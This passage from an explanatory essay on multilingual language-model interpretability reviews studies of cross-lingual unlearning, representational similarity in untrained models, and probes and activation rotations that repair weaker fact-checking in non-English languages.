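Some explanations locate a fact in particular weights. If the same weights store the fact for every language, removing it in English should also remove it in Spanish. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, tested this with TOFU, a set of facts about fictional authors. They translated it into Chinese, Hindi, Italian and Spanish, and wrote the Chinese and Hindi versions in Latin letters as well.

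They compared several unlearning methods. Most of these train the model to make the unwanted answers less likely. Lizzo and Heck's own method, UNLEARN, instead looks for directions in the weights that are specific to the unwanted facts and removes them. TOFU measures forgetting with a statistical test that compares the model with one that never learned the facts. A p-value above 0.1 counts as success because the test can't tell the two apart. (Lizzo and Heck describe this as a comparison with the original model, but that would reverse its meaning and is probably a slip.)

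In multilingual models such as Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23, only UNLEARN made models forget in a language other than the one it targeted. This is weaker evidence about shared storage than it seems, because most of the other methods also failed when both the unlearning and the test were in English. Like the agreement probes that were at chance in Hindi, these methods had no initial success that could transfer to another language. NPO did make models forget in English, though it considerably reduced their general ability, and the forgetting did not transfer across languages. This result is better evidence that a method can suppress English answers while leaving the fact accessible in Spanish.

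The effects of UNLEARN carried over better from English to other languages than in reverse, and less well for Hindi and Chinese. Unlearning in English carried over better to Hindi in Latin letters than to Hindi in its usual script. The facts are the same in both, so the difference must come from the written form. Removing the facts in several languages together also improved forgetting in a language left out of the removal.

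Lizzo and Heck then separated the weight directions that UNLEARN found into shared and language-specific ones. Removing the shared directions harmed performance in all the languages, while removing the specific ones mainly affected one language. This suggests that the models store the facts partly in a form shared across languages. But the facts are fictional, so the models had to learn them through extra training. If that training included each translation separately, the models may have stored these facts more separately than facts they learned from ordinary text.

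### Similarity in models that have learned nothing

Structural similarity could also come from the design of transformers, in which case it would be weak evidence about what a model has learned. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 English reasoning problems. Average CKA between models was 0.864 with random weights, before training, and 0.612 after training. They conclude that much of the similarity between models comes from architecture and that training makes models less alike.

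The CKA figures are weak evidence for this. With 800 items, the noise formula from the image experiments gives a chance level of 0.66 for models 1,536 numbers wide and 0.84 for models 4,096 wide, so 0.864 may not be far above chance. The choice of layers also matters, because including the tokens' starting vectors would lower an average considerably. The trained models had a CKA of 0.944 in the middle layers and 0.917 in deep ones, both higher than the untrained average, but 0.000 for the starting vectors. That last score is probably zero because Usama and Chang used the last token, which is the same for every problem if the prompts have a common ending.

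Neighbour overlap supports the objection more strongly. It was 0.592 for untrained models and 0.435 for trained ones, compared with about 0.006 by chance. As with photographs, random weights can preserve similarities already in the inputs, such as shared words.

The same effect can occur between translations. Suppose an untrained model gives every token a random vector of the same length, at right angles to all the others, and we average these vectors over each sentence. The cosine between two sentences then depends only on the tokens they share. "The cat is asleep." and "The dog is asleep." share four of five tokens, which gives 0.80, while the cat sentence and "The train is late." share three, which gives 0.60. In French, with "endormi" split into three tokens as before, the cat and dog sentences share six of seven tokens, which gives 0.86. If "Le train est en retard." has six tokens, it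 shares three with the cat sentence, which gives 0.46. In both languages, the dog sentence is closer to the cat sentence than the train sentence is, even though the model is untrained.

The English and French cat sentences have a cosine of only 0.17 in this example, because they share only the full stop. The architecture objection is therefore stronger against structural scores than against positional ones. An untrained baseline addresses this objection, but a shuffled control doesn't, because shuffling also destroys the matching pattern of repeated words. Leino and Tiedemann's trained Finnish–English models scored far above their untrained one.

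Usama and Chang also argue that models share information without using it. They trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a problem and applied them to other models. Accuracy was 66 percent, compared with 62.9 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that the probes used changed only 1.5 to 5.5 percent of answers, depending on the test. But a direction that predicts success may reflect how hard the problem is, and a model could solve the problem without using an estimate of its difficulty. Like Bogdanov and Huang's feature swaps, the result supports the general warning that models may not use the information they share, but it is little evidence about states that carry the content of an answer. Interventions like the ones on negation are the appropriate test for those states, and researchers need to run them in each language that the explanation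 is supposed to cover.

### Right in English and wrong in Chinese

*Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) gives the example of a model that correctly names the capital of Canada in English but not in Chinese. Suppose it answers "Ottawa" in English and 多伦多 (Toronto) in Chinese. Its activations for the two prompts must differ in some way that affects the answer, so an explanation of why the answers differ has to include something specific to one of the languages.

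The language-specific part of an activation can be small and still change the answer. Suppose that just before the answer, each activation is the sum of a shared part of length 10 and a language part of length 2, and that the shared part and the two language parts are all at right angles to each other. The cosine between the English and Chinese activations is then 100/104, or 0.96. In English, the shared part gives "Ottawa" a score 1 point higher than "Toronto", and the language part makes no difference. In Chinese, the shared part has the same effect, but the language part raises Toronto's score by 2 points relative to Ottawa's, perhaps because Chinese texts mention Toronto more often. Toronto therefore scores 1 point higher, which makes it 2.7 times as probable as Ottawa. Averaging the activations over many languages would make the shared part clearer and remove most of the part that causes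 the mistake.

The mistake could also arise earlier. Patching can distinguish the possibilities, ideally with activations averaged over several languages in which the model answers correctly.

| Where the Chinese run goes wrong | Result of patching |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't connect 加拿大 with its representation of Canada | Patching the country's activation corrects the answer |
| The model represents Canada well but fails to recall its capital | Patching the country doesn't help, but patching the last token after recall does |
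| The model recalls Ottawa but fails to turn it into the Chinese word | Neither patch helps, and the error appears only in late layers |

Published studies point to more than one cause of inconsistency between languages. *Lost in Multilinguality* identifies the step from the shared format to the target language as the main problem. *Paths Not Taken* describes errors in which the model finds the correct answer in English but still answers wrongly, and errors in which it never finds the answer. *PolyFact* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 often wrote incoherent text, and that in languages with the Latin alphabet it sometimes gave the right answer in English. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) found inconsistency in four models from 2025, Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3 30B and Llama 4 Maverick, so the problem isn't limited to old or tiny models.

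In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's weaker fact-checking in some languages comes from information it has but doesn't use. They asked eight models, in eight languages, whether 1,500 claims were true. Llama 3.2 3B had an AUROC of 0.857 in English but 0.523 in Arabic, where guessing would give 0.5. Yet a probe trained on its Arabic activations reached 0.871.

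If $P$ is the probe's score and $V$ is the score of the model's own verdicts, the gap between English and another language splits into two parts:

$$V_{\text{en}}-V_{\text{other}}=(P_{\text{en}}-P_{\text{other}})+\big[(P_{\text{other}}-V_{\text{other}})-(P_{\text{en}}-V_{\text{en}})\big]$$

The part in round brackets is the difference in how well the activations represent truth, which averaged 0.026 over models and languages. The part in square brackets is the extra loss between the activations and the verdict, which averaged 0.021. But the probes learned from 750 labelled claims of the same kind, so they may have picked up patterns in how the false claims were made. Comparing them with a classifier given only the words would show how much this matters.

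Ahmad and colleagues then tested whether the activations were in the wrong position for the later layers. They used translated claims to fit a rotation and a shift that map each language's activations onto the English ones, and applied them at up to three layers while the model ran. They used the truth labels only to choose the layers. The table shows the AUROC of two models' verdicts with and without this mapping.

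| Language | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.857 | 0.834 |
| German | 0.851 → 0.856 | 0.807 → 0.847 |
| Polish | 0.794 → 0.829 | 0.802 → 0.878 |
| Portuguese | 0.787 → 0.840 | 0.646 → 0.896 |
| Russian | 0.787 → 0.838 | 0.791 → 0.869 |
| Chinese | 0.772 → 0.798 | 0.659 → 0.702 |
| Turkish | 0.669 → 0.798 | 0.639 → 0.795 |
| Arabic | 0.523 → 0.841 | 0.585 → 0.674 |

A fixed rotation and shift can't add information about individual claims, so the Arabic activations in Llama must already have contained what the later layers needed. Across all models and the seven other languages, the average was 0.820 without this correction and 0.853 with it. It fell to 0.621 when the researchers scrambled the pairs of claims before fitting the correction, so the pairing also matters. This is strong evidence that activations can be similar in structure without being similar in position,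 as the model's later layers require.

After the correction, Mistral did better in Portuguese than in English, so the correction doesn't simply move every language to where English is, although choosing the layers by their results may have contributed to this. The correction did little for Arabic in DeepSeek 67B, where the score rose only from 0.642 to 0.658, so the explanation for Llama's failures in Arabic doesn't necessarily apply to another model.

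Even after the correction, the models misjudged in another language 12.3 percent of the claims they had judged correctly in English, down from 15.7 percent. A single rotation and shift for all Chinese prompts can correct an error that affects Chinese as a whole. But if a model favours Toronto only when the question is about Canada, correcting that would require finding the part of the activation specific to that fact in Chinese.
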